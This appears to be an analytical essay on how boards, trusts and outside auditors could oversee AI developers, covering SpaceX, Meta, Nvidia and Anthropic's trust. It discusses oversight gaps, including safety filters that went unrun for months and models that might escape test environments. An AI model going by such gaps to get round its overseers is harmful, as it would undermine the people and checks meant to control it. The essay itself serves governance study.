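SpaceX said in its filing that Botha had no personal financial stake in the company and that there was no arrangement behind his selection. But Sequoia's stake was worth more than $20 billion before the listing and around $35 billion after it. SpaceX pays its outside directors nothing, in cash or shares, so they have no fees to lose by opposing Musk, but they must have another reason to serve, such as a fund's investment or a long friendship.

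Social ties to the chief executive seem to affect how directors behave. In *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim looked for shared backgrounds between directors and chief executives at the hundred largest US companies, such as the same home region, university or military service. By the usual definition 87% of the boards were independent, but only 62% were once Hwang and Kim counted social ties. Boards that met this stricter test paid their chief executives less and were more likely to replace them after poor results.

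### Who would sit on the Accord's committees?

By early December 2026, none of the three founder-controlled signatories (SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet) had publicly named a committee for the Accord, but the target date for a first meeting was not until 31 January 2027. Meta and Alphabet could give the job to the board committees that already deal with risk.

SpaceX has fewer directors to choose from. Botha's arrival took its board to nine, by The Next Web's count. Donald Harrison, an Alphabet executive, resigned in November, according to Free Press Journal's *SpaceX Board Member Donald Harrison Resigns After 11 Years* (2026). Eight directors remain if SpaceX has added nobody since. Two of them, Musk and the chief operating officer, Gwynne Shotwell, run the company. The Next Web described four others as long-time allies of Musk.

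That leaves Botha and the venture capitalist Randy Glein. Both already represent SpaceX on the special committee for the possible merger with Tesla, according to a press report relayed by TMTPost's *SpaceX和特斯拉委派五名董事负责合并谈判* (2026). A safety committee of these two would meet the exchange's independence test, but they would have very little time for it, and neither is known as a specialist in AI safety.

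### Do independent boards perform differently?

Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black ran the first large, long-term test in *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (2002). They scored the boards of more than 900 large US companies by subtracting each board's share of insiders from its share of independent directors, then compared the scores with profits, sales, market value and stock returns between 1985 and 1995. Companies with more independent boards did no better, and there were hints that they did worse. Companies in trouble tended to add independent directors, which could have hidden a benefit, but Bhagat and Black allowed for this and still found none.

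This result is weak evidence about AI safety. A director who stops a lucrative but dangerous release makes the company less profitable, so a board that did its safety job well could look useless or harmful in such data.

Investors seem to value independent directors. In *The Value of Independent Directors* (2010), Bang Dang Nguyen and Kasper Meisner Nielsen studied how share prices changed when directors died suddenly. Sudden deaths are close to random, so studying them avoids the problem of troubled companies choosing different boards. Share prices fell by 0.85% on average after the death of an independent director. That is a modest effect, and it measures the director's value to shareholders, who may not care about the same risks as the public.

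*When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), by Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas, examines the effects of a 2002 change in the law. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress required audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors. Some companies already complied, while others had to bring in outsiders. The paper compares the two groups using data from 2000 to 2005. It also estimates how hard each company was for an outsider to understand, based on how many financial analysts followed it and how accurate and consistent their profit forecasts were.

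The new outside directors made little difference on average, because performance improved at companies they could easily understand and got worse at companies they couldn't.

For safety decisions, an AI developer is more like the hard cases in the study, although Meta and Alphabet would probably count as easy to understand by this measure because dozens of analysts follow them. Those analysts forecast advertising revenue and don't know whether an unreleased model can break out of its test environment. A part-time director may not know either. An external auditor who reports directly to the directors could make this information easier for them to get, which may be the best argument for putting the Accord's third and fourth layers together.

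### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

*Co-opted Boards* (2014), by Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen, proposes a different way to measure independence. It calls directors "co-opted" if they joined the board after the chief executive took office, since the chief executive probably had a say in choosing them. In its data on large and medium-sized US companies from 1996 to 2010, a little under half of the directors were co-opted on average.

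As the share of co-opted directors (those who joined after the chief executive) rose, the board became less likely to dismiss the chief executive for poor results. It also paid the chief executive more, without tying the pay more closely to performance, and the company invested more. Independent directors who were co-opted behaved as if they were not independent. The share of directors who were independent and had joined before the chief executive was a better predictor of the board's vigilance than the usual count of independent directors.

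Causation may also run partly in the other direction. A successful chief executive stays for a long time, so newer directors gradually fill the board, and they have little reason to dismiss someone who is performing well. Coles and colleagues controlled for time in office, but no statistical control can completely separate the two explanations.

Of the studies here, this one probably applies best to AI developers, because it measures whether directors stand up to a chief executive as well as how much money the company makes. It is also discouraging, because Zuckerberg and Musk have run Meta and SpaceX since founding them. No director was there before them, so the co-opted share of both boards is as high as it can be. At Alphabet, some directors joined before Pichai became chief executive in 2019, but Page and Brin, who control the shareholder vote, were there before all of them.

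These cases are also more extreme than those in the study, where most chief executives could not elect the board themselves. Evidence on companies with a dominant shareholder is a little more encouraging. *Dominant Shareholders, Corporate Boards, and Corporate Value* (2008), by Jay Dahya, Orlin Dimitrov and John McConnell, examined 799 such companies in 22 countries. Companies with a higher proportion of independent directors were worth more, especially in countries where the law protected investors poorly. The directors may have restrained the dominant shareholder. Or shareholders who meant to behave well may have appointed independent directors to prove it, in which case the same appointments would achieve less under a founder with other intentions.

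### What banks learned about risk officers

All of these studies concern ordinary business performance. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli looked at rare, severe losses, which are closer to the problem in AI, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013). They studied 72 large US bank groups between 1995 and 2010 and scored each on the strength and independence of its risk management. A bank scored higher if:

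- its chief risk officer was a senior executive and among the five best-paid people in the company;
- the risk officer's pay was high relative to the chief executive's;
- the board's risk committee met often and included an independent director with banking experience.

Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares fell less on their worst days. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year went with a lower risk of extreme losses and higher profits in the next. The pattern held when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, so it doesn't just reflect permanent differences between careful and careless banks. But a bank whose leaders became more cautious might have strengthened its risk team and cut its risks at the same time.

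This suggests that the head of the Accord's internal team should be senior and well paid, with regular access to a committee that knows the subject. But banks have decades of data on defaults and visits from government examiners, while AI developers have no long record of comparable disasters and no settled way to measure how close one is. The losses in the study also fell on the banks' shareholders, at least at first, so the banks had a financial reason to listen to their risk officers. A developer's owners would bear only part of the losses from a very large AI disaster, as the earlier calculation showed.

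### Letting other shareholders choose

If directors are loyal to whoever gives them their seats, one remedy is to let someone other than the founder choose some of them. *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (2017), by Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani, proposes letting public investors elect some directors, veto the founder's candidates, or decide alone whether a director gets another term. These directors would have a special role only in decisions where the founder's interests conflict with those of other investors. The founder would stay in charge of the company's strategy.

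Israel generally requires listed companies to have at least two "external directors". A candidate needs a majority of the votes cast by shareholders other than the controller, unless those who object hold no more than 2% of the company's votes. External directors serve three-year terms, normally for up to nine years, and all of them sit on the audit committee. Since 2011, an investor with 1% of the votes has been able to nominate a sitting external director for another term, and the other shareholders can re-elect that director even if the controller objects.

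Italy reserves at least one board seat for a candidate from a list put forward by minority shareholders, but at many smaller companies no investor submits a list. The system gives other shareholders more power when the largest one lacks a majority. In 2018 the hedge fund Elliott won ten of the fifteen seats at Telecom Italia, defeating the French company Vivendi, which owned about 24%. If a founder held 61% of the votes, minority shareholders under the Italian system would get one or two directors who could ask questions, but the rest of the board could outvote them.

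Delaware law already allows something similar. A company's charter can let ordinary shareholders elect some directors as a separate group, and then only that group can remove them without cause. SpaceX, in Texas, used the same kind of provision for the opposite purpose, letting holders of its ten-vote shares elect a majority of the board. A founder would have to agree to give ordinary shareholders this right, or investors would have to demand it before the company went public.

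Two attempts by Meta to issue non-voting shares show why the choice of directors matters. The shares would let Zuckerberg sell more of his stake without losing control. For the first attempt, in 2016, Facebook set up a committee of three independent directors, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, to negotiate with him. Shareholders sued, and their court filings quoted text messages in which Andreessen told Zuckerberg about the other members' concerns and advised him how to answer them. Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, just before the case was due to go to trial.

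Meta's second attempt to issue non-voting shares has got further. In October 2026 a new committee of independent directors unanimously recommended the plan, according to Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026). Zuckerberg's holding companies, with 56.1% of the votes, then approved it in writing, and no other shareholder voted. The plan does restrict Zuckerberg. He can sell the new shares only under an agreement with the company, and later issues depend on ambitious share-price targets. Directors chosen by the other shareholders might have obtained more concessions or rejected the plan.

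Directors elected by investors have a weakness as a check on AI safety, because investors may want a profitable but dangerous model released as much as the founder does. Bebchuk and Hamdani's proposal would also give these directors no special say over a release, since it isn't the kind of conflict of interest they had in mind. A company could widen the directors' role to cover safety, or give the right to appoint them to a body with no money at stake, such as a trust.

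### Making overseers hard to dismiss

Another remedy is to leave the founder some say over appointments but make directors hard to dismiss. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) takes the idea from the US government. The Federal Reserve's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, a president needs a good reason to remove them, and the Fed earns its own income. They can therefore raise interest rates before an election without losing their jobs or their budget.

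Caputo wanted protection for the staff who test models as well as for directors. In 2024, OpenAI's leaders appointed the Safety Advisory Group, whose members rotated every year and had no protection from dismissal. The board relied on this group to tell it when the chief executive was taking too much risk. Caputo suggested that the board should approve the group's members, and that they should be hard to remove and have separate funding that didn't depend on the company's growth.

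These rules would be easier to adopt for staff than for directors. A company can promise that the chief executive won't dismiss the head of safety without a committee's consent, but a founder with most of the votes can usually remove directors or wait for their terms to end.

Job protection has drawbacks too. It slows decisions, as Caputo acknowledged, and protects people who turn out to be incompetent or obstructive. The US Supreme Court has been cutting back job protection for government officials since at least 2020, on the ground that it limits the president's constitutional authority over the executive branch. That objection doesn't apply to a private company, where the founder can agree to be bound.

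### The privacy committee that regulators imposed on Facebook

Meta has had a board committee with some of these protections for years, because a regulator required it. In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused Facebook of breaking a privacy order it had accepted in 2012. The case arose from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on up to 87 million users. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, and to follow a new order for 20 years. A federal judge approved the settlement in April 2020.

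The arrangement resembles the Accord, which Zuckerberg helped draft seven years later, but it is stricter at almost every point:

| | The Accord (2026) | Facebook's order (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Each company designs its own | Staff must review the privacy risks of every new or changed product |
| Inside the company | An internal team | Compliance officers whom only the board's privacy committee can dismiss |
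| Outside the company | An auditor that the company hires | An assessor whom the FTC must approve and can remove |
| On the board | An independent committee, with no stated rules on who picks it | Independent directors chosen by an independent nominating committee |
| If the company breaks its promise | No legal penalty | Fines and further court orders |

According to the FTC's announcement, only a supermajority of the board can dismiss a member of the privacy committee. The assessor reports to the committee every quarter and must gather its own evidence rather than rely on management's word. The previous order also required outside assessments, and the accounting firm PwC found Facebook's privacy controls effective in a period that included the Cambridge Analytica affair. Zuckerberg must personally certify every quarter that the company is complying, and a false certification could expose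 him to civil or criminal penalties.

The FTC said the order would end Zuckerberg's "unfettered control" over privacy decisions. Two of its five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it did not change Facebook's business model or hold Zuckerberg personally responsible for the company's past conduct. Zuckerberg also kept voting control, so he elects the independent directors who nominate the committee's members and can decline to re-elect any director at the annual meeting.

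The assessor turned out to be useful. In May 2023 the FTC said the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's privacy programme that posed substantial risks to the public. The FTC also accused the company of misleading parents about whom their children could talk to on its Messenger Kids app, and of giving some app developers more access to users' data than it had admitted. Some of this conduct dated from before the new order took effect.

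The FTC proposed much tougher terms. Meta would have to stop making money from the data of users under 18, and it could not launch new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme fully complied. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a ban on releases until an outside auditor was satisfied. Meta called the proposal a political stunt and challenged it in two lawsuits. Judges refused to halt the FTC's case in 2023 and 2024. Two years after the proposal, however, the agency had still not imposed the new terms, and an AI model released at the start of such a dispute would be obsolete by the time it ended.

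Other evidence came from lawsuits by people with no role in the arrangement. In September 2025 Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, which Meta owns, alleged that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data and that the company had punished him for raising the problem. Meta denied this. The plaintiffs in the shareholder suit claimed that the board had agreed to overpay the FTC in 2019 so that the agency would not name Zuckerberg as a defendant. He and other directors settled the suit in July 2025, so no judge ruled on the claim.

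The privacy committee has left much less of a public record than the assessor. The order gave it oversight of the programme but no explicit veto over products, and it is not publicly known to have stopped one. It may have improved products in private, but the visible pressure on Meta came from the assessor, whose findings reached a regulator that could act on them.

### Nvidia's board dismisses its founder, briefly

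Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and has led it ever since, but he owns less than 4% of its shares, and they carry no extra voting power. Its directors could therefore dismiss him without fearing that he would immediately replace them. They dismissed him in November 2026 and reinstated him eleven days later.

The crisis began with reports about Huang's personal life, including one of an affair with a woman whom US intelligence suspected of being a Chinese asset (Huang disputes that she was one). *Jensen Huang Resigns, Nvidia Shares Tumble* (Barmann, 2026) reports that he resigned less than a day after news that the board was considering his removal. The board unanimously accepted his resignation and made the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, interim chief executive. On 17 November the board's new chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors that it did not intend to bring Huang back,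 but on 23 November it voted unanimously to reinstate him.

Nvidia's board faced pressure from several sides at once to reinstate Jensen Huang. Employees posted more than 1,600 comments on an internal page urging his return, according to Lilly (2026, *NVIDIA Staff Rally For Jensen's Return In Internal Post Topping 1,600 Comments*). A petition passed 150,000 signatures, and Musk and many other technology founders lobbied for him. Trump dialled into a board meeting to argue for his reinstatement, according to Kahn (2026, *Incompetent or pragmatic?*). Nvidia had meanwhile lost more than $2.5 trillion in market value within weeks, according to Bomey (2026, *Nvidia board shows "lack of backbone" in re-hiring Jensen Huang*).

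*Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the shares were up about 34% by midday on the day Huang returned. If the whole rise was due to his return, investors thought Nvidia was worth about a quarter less without him (1 − 1/1.34 ≈ 25%), or roughly $1 trillion for a company worth about $4 trillion. A founder whose absence would cost shareholders that much has little need of ten-vote shares to have power over the board.

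The directors had avoided some of the mistakes that OpenAI's board made in 2023. They gave a reason that people could understand, a breach of the company's code of conduct, and their interim chief executive was a senior colleague who stayed in the job. But they had no succession plan, as Linda Ford of the Chartered Governance Institute pointed out to Kahn. The board had no chairman until Huang resigned. As many as 60 people reported directly to him, so anyone else would have found it difficult to take over quickly.

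The directors' own backgrounds may have contributed. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO*, listed their ties to the company:

- Three have served since 1993, and two of those were early investors in Nvidia.
- Jones and a fourth long-serving director are former executives of Synopsys, a chip-design software company that had Nvidia as a customer.
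- The lead independent director, Stephen Neal, is chairman emeritus of Nvidia's longtime law firm.

Nada Kakabadse, a governance professor at Henley Business School, said that directors should serve for eight years at most, because after that they are no longer independent. But the long-serving directors had first accepted Huang's resignation, and newer colleagues with fewer ties joined them in reversing it, so long friendships can't explain the whole reversal.

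Governance experts disagreed about whether the board had failed. Charles Elson, formerly of the University of Delaware, told Bomey that it had shown a "total lack of backbone". Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School told Kahn that the directors had done their duty, because their job is to create long-term value for shareholders and investors were delighted. If Fried is right, the precedent is worrying for AI safety, because directors who removed a founder for taking dangerous risks could see the share price collapse and conclude that their duty was to bring the founder back. Delaying one model would probably cost the company far less than losing the founder, unless the founder threatened to resign over the delay.

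Nvidia's board kept some checks in place. Nvidia said a committee of independent directors, with its own lawyers, would finish investigating the suspected foreign intelligence effort aimed at Huang. A second independent committee now oversees export controls and national security, and the company is looking for a chief compliance officer who will report to a board committee. The second committee's stated job does not include the safety of AI models, so Nvidia may need another committee for the Accord. If the investigation ends badly for Huang, the directors will have to decide whether to part with him again, knowing the harm it caused them the first time.

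## Does it help if an outside trust appoints the directors?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic's founders control the vote on the other three. The arrangement is meant to keep the board from answering mainly to founders or investors, but it faces more pressure from investors now because Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026.

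### One share for the founders and one for the trust

The structure appears in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that the company filed in October. It has five classes of share:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, investors and the founders | One per share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
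| T | The trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The single Class F share gives Anthropic's founders 50.1% of the votes, however many other shares the company issues or they give away. Based on the share counts in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, each of the seven founders owns about 1.4% of the company, or about 10% together. If their shares carried ten votes each, that 10% stake would give them about 53% of the votes, so their majority looks ordinary today. But they have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would leave them with about 17% of the votes if they held ten-vote shares.

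Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can't use the founders' share alone because he owns it jointly with his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. An eighth co-founder, Ben Mann, is not in the group (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). If a majority of the seven owners can't agree, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A votes, which lets the other shareholders decide. Unlike Musk and Zuckerberg, Dario Amodei therefore needs support from other founders.

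The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the group for 90 days. The board then becomes staggered, with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust should gain power as the founders leave.

Anthropic counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules because the trust elects most of its board. KSL reported that Anthropic uses the exemption for such companies to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the board's nominating committee.

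### How trustees get their seats and lose them

Anthropic chose the first five trustees in 2023, including Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, and Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Two Harvard legal scholars, Fried and Reiter (2026), report in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that serving trustees choose new ones after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Terms last one year, so a trustee who falls out with the others could soon lose their seat.

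In late October 2026 the trust had four members and one empty seat. Its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and is the only trustee left from 2023. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist.

Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the trust's share pays no dividends. Anthropic gives the trust a modest sum for its expenses. But a trustee can later take a job at the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined the trust in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no evidence that Cuéllar was lenient with the company, but a trustee who wants a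 similar job has a reason to stay on good terms with management.

Kahn also reported that the trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially about AI's risks. They probably hear about important models this way. Their formal rights seemed weaker. The charter that Fried and Reiter examined in the spring entitled the trustees to five days' notice of certain major transactions, which would not normally include releasing a model.

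A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Advisers who helped design the trust called this power a "failsafe" and said the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. Fried and Reiter called it a "kill switch" and noted that Anthropic did not disclose the percentage.

### What changed between 2023 and the listing

In 2023 Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presented the trust as a way to balance profit and public benefit when its decisions might have consequences "far beyond Anthropic". The trust's power over the board has grown since then, but so has the founders' power over everything else:

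| | 2023 | Spring 2026 | After the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors the trust can appoint | One of five, rising to three | Four of seven | Four of seven |
| Who elects the others | Holders of common and preferred shares | Holders of common and preferred shares | General shareholders, with 50.1% of the votes in the founders' hands |
| Who can override the trustees | A large majority of shareholders | A large majority of shareholders | The founders and employees together |

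The last entry comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus. It is the change that matters most in a dispute between the founders and the trust. Before the listing, the founders would have needed the support of many outside investors to abolish the trust, whereas now the people they have to persuade are their own employees.

The removal of a voting rule also helps the trust. In the spring, some board decisions needed the support of either 61% of the directors, meaning five of the seven, or a particular director whom investors had chosen, so the trust's four directors could not make those decisions alone. By October the charter no longer contained this rule, according to the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

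### The founders want to release a model and the trustees object

Suppose the founders plan to release a model on Friday, and on Monday the trustees learn of test results that they find alarming. The dispute might go like this:

1. On Monday the trustees tell Dario Amodei to wait. He can ignore them, because the prospectus denies them any authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, pointed out.
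2. By Wednesday the trustees persuade the directors to hold an emergency meeting. If all four of the trust's directors vote for a delay, they outvote the other three, and the chief executive has to obey. But these directors owe their legal duty to the company and don't have to follow the trustees' wishes.
3. If one of the four refuses, the trustees can remove that director and appoint another. The trust holds the only Class T share, so it doesn't need to campaign for other shareholders' votes. The paperwork might take a day, but finding a qualified person who will join a board in the middle of a fight could take weeks.
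4. The new majority orders the delay. If Amodei releases the model anyway, the board can dismiss him. The founders can't vote the trust's directors out, because their 50.1% doesn't count in elections for those seats.
5. The founders ask the employees to help them override the trust. A listed company normally has to give shareholders notice before a vote, so this would probably take several weeks.

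The trust could stop the release within days if its four directors supported it, but otherwise the model would probably be out before the trustees had replaced any directors. A new board could still withdraw the model, because Anthropic runs its Claude models on computers it controls and does not publish their weights, but it couldn't undo what people had already done with the model.

Even so, Anthropic's founders are in a weaker position than Zuckerberg, who could replace Meta's whole board by himself. They would have to win over their employees first, and that delay would also give a regulator time to step in.

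The second step depends on the decision reaching the board. Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told him he had not seen "any explicit mandate" to defer to the board. The board can always take the decision itself, because the company's managers work under its authority. But if no rule requires managers to bring the decision to the board, the directors have to find out about the release and put it on the agenda themselves. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, has a written right to halt a release.

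Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which could also serve as the committee in the Accord. Its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has experience of waiting for approval to sell drugs, but neither man is a specialist in AI safety.

### How independent is the trust?

The founders helped choose the first trustees. Frazier called relying on five people for such decisions "a gamble of sorts" on their character, and said the founders' involvement could either protect the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Anthropic can reply that somebody had to make the first appointments and that most of those trustees have left. But the company still has a say in who replaces them, and Shah has been a trustee since the start.

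Critics also complain that the trust has been slow to use its power. It could fill its first board seat from the autumn of 2023 but did not do so until May 2024. It could have chosen a majority of the board from late 2024, but its appointees did not become a majority until Narasimhan joined in April 2026. Even that depends on who counts as an appointee, because Fried and Reiter listed Daniela Amodei among the trust's four directors. She is a founder and runs the company every day, which makes her a strange choice for a seat that is supposed to check the founders.

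By October the balance on the board had changed again. The list in loops shows Daniela Amodei as a director elected by ordinary shareholders and Liddell as the trust's appointee. One of the trust's seats was empty, so the board had three trust directors and three others, and the charter let the chief executive break a tie. The trust's directors could not have stopped Dario Amodei without winning over one of the others. Trustees may reasonably take time to find good directors, but they could lose their board majority by leaving a seat empty.

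Another concern is that none of the four trustees in October is mainly known for work on AI safety, although Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that the trust was intended to have members with expertise in that field, among others. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. Trustees who only pick directors need to recognise when a director has misunderstood a model's test results, even if they may not need to understand the results themselves. Christiano would have been much better placed to do that.

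Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two companies can do much good, because rivals will rush to take any profitable opportunity that the guarded companies give up. Anthropic has already faced this pressure. In February 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report they quote, it loosened a promise to pause work on dangerous models and said it would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. The trust did not prevent the change, although the trustees may have agreed with it.

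Public shareholders have little power over the trust or the founders. Anthropic warned them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote. They can sue over how the directors balance profit and public benefit, but that is unlikely to help them much in a dispute about a delay. Before the listing, the trust's terms also let groups of shareholders sue to enforce the trust if they had owned enough stock for long enough. Shareholders could use such a suit to help the trust if management ignored its rights, or to harass it if the trustees gave up too much profit.

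### The ice-cream company whose board chose itself

The best-known precedent for guardians who choose their own successors is the board of the American ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the two agreed to keep a partly independent board at the new subsidiary. Fried and Reiter describe the arrangement in detail. Nine of the eleven seats went to directors who elected their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could request the removal of one of them. These directors looked after the company's social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever controlled the subsidiary's money and operations and appointed its chief executive.

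The board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private for two decades. According to the board, its objections persuaded Unilever to keep a Vermont factory open in 2008.

The arrangement broke down over Israel. From about 2014, activists pressed the board to end sales in the territories that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. In July 2021 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, had Ben & Jerry's announce that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel and the territories. Israeli law did not allow him to refuse customers because of their location, so ending sales in the territories meant ending them in Israel too. The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, added a promise to stay in Israel through "a different arrangement", which the board publicly disowned.

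At least half a dozen US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value in a short time, though disappointing results published around then probably explain part of the fall. An activist investor, Nelson Peltz, joined its board a year later.

In June 2022 Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by giving him the right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories for as long as he liked, under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors' attempt to end the sales had helped to make them permanent. The directors sued Unilever and won some concessions in a settlement, including $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups, but sued again in 2024 over how Unilever was carrying out that settlement.

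In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands into The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed the bylaws to limit directors to nine years, which disqualified Mittal and two colleagues. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By January 2026 only the two company appointees remained, and in May the former directors were still challenging the changes in court.

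Fried and Reiter blame the guardians, who in their view hurt Unilever's investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, instead presents the case as a warning about parent companies that nobody can check.

Both accounts are partly right. The directors chose a dispute they had little chance of winning, but they were also poorly placed to win any serious one. Their seats were secure for more than 20 years, but Unilever controlled the chief executive, the staff and the money, so it could work around them. Eventually the new owner changed the rules that kept them in office. Anthropic's trust has more power over the company because its directors can dismiss the chief executive, but the trust could also lose its position if others changed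 its terms.

### Should guardians come with a shut-off?

Fried and Reiter conclude that there should be a way to shut off the guardians' power. People usually worry that guardians will do too little, because founders, investors and employees with shares all push them to put profit first. Fried and Reiter think guardians may also do too much. Nobody can dismiss guardians who go wrong, and no bonus scheme can reward them for benefiting humanity.

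Fried and Reiter's second example, OpenAI's board in 2023, is weaker than Ben & Jerry's, because WilmerHale did not find that safety concerns had caused Altman's dismissal. They know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians of this kind: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Investors could influence the guardians without ever using the shut-off. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that if investors strongly dislike a plan, "I expect the guardians will back off." The guardians could still push the company in a safer direction, but not too far. Fried and Reiter expect investors not to use the shut-off when humanity really is in danger, because investors would share the fear or would worry about public anger and government intervention. Fried acknowledged to Gioino that Anthropic's version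 was untested.

One objection to a shut-off is that it gives control back to the investors whom the guardians are supposed to restrain. Investors may well agree to stop a model that everyone can see is dangerous, but guardians are hardly needed in that case. Guardians matter most when the evidence is disputed and a release would make a lot of money, which is also when investors are most likely to think them unreasonable. Fried and Reiter accept part of this objection, saying that a shut-off makes guardians more likely to do too little.

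How much this matters depends on how often the shut-off would hit the wrong target. Let *q* be the chance that a decision to block a release is mistaken, *a* the chance that the shut-off overturns a mistaken decision, and *b* the chance that it overturns a correct one. If a mistaken block costs *C* and a dangerous release does expected harm *H*, a shut-off is worth having when

*qaC* > (1 − *q*)*bH*.

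Suppose nine blocks in ten are mistaken and each costs $50 billion, and the shut-off overturns 90% of the mistaken blocks but only 30% of the correct ones. The left side is then $40.5 billion. If a dangerous release does $200 billion of expected harm, the right side is $6 billion and the shut-off is clearly worthwhile. If the expected harm is $2 trillion, the right side is $60 billion and the public is better off without one. So a shut-off that makes sense for an ice-cream company could be a bad idea for an AI developer, even if its guardians are usually wrong. The calculation leaves out cases where guardians see a real danger but say nothing because they fear the shut-off.

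Fried and Reiter wrote before Anthropic announced the founders' share, when the shut-off belonged to a large majority of investors. If founders and employees can now use it together, as Mowshowitz says, the founders can try to remove an overseer for blocking their own decision. The employees are some protection, because many may have joined Anthropic out of worry about AI, and the founders would have to explain to them why the trust should be removed. But OpenAI's staff quickly sided with their chief executive in 2023.

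A company could make the shut-off safer by excluding the votes of the founders whose decision the trustees had blocked and requiring whoever wanted to use it to explain why in public. It could also keep the block in place for several months after the vote, to give a regulator or a court time to look at the evidence. Giving employees a deciding vote is a reasonable start, but many of them own shares in Anthropic, and blocking an important model would probably make those shares less valuable.

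## What can an external audit of an AI developer find out?

Directors and trustees can only block a dangerous release if they know about the danger, and most of what they know comes from people who want to release the model. An external auditor gives them a second source. The auditor might test a model, audit the company's safety controls, or check a claim the company has published.

Anthropic's filters against biological weapons show how these jobs differ. The filters are classifiers, programs that block a conversation if the model starts to help someone build a weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters did not run on the contractor chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its risk report of August 2026. Someone who tested the public version of Claude during those months would probably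 have seen the filters work. An auditor of the controls would have asked whether the filters ran on all of the company's traffic, and could have found the gap in the logs. If Anthropic had claimed in public that the filters covered every use, a reviewer of that claim would have asked for the evidence.

A reviewer can also find that a claim lacks support without finding that it is false. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) wrote in May, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR was criticizing Anthropic's argument, so the risk could still have been low.

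People in the field use the word "audit" loosely. METR wrote in an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it "has not intended to claim to have audited anything", but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts one of METR's later reviews among the first audits of a frontier developer. Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author, works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and three of the contributors work at METR. The paper defines an audit as an outside check of a developer's safety claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information.

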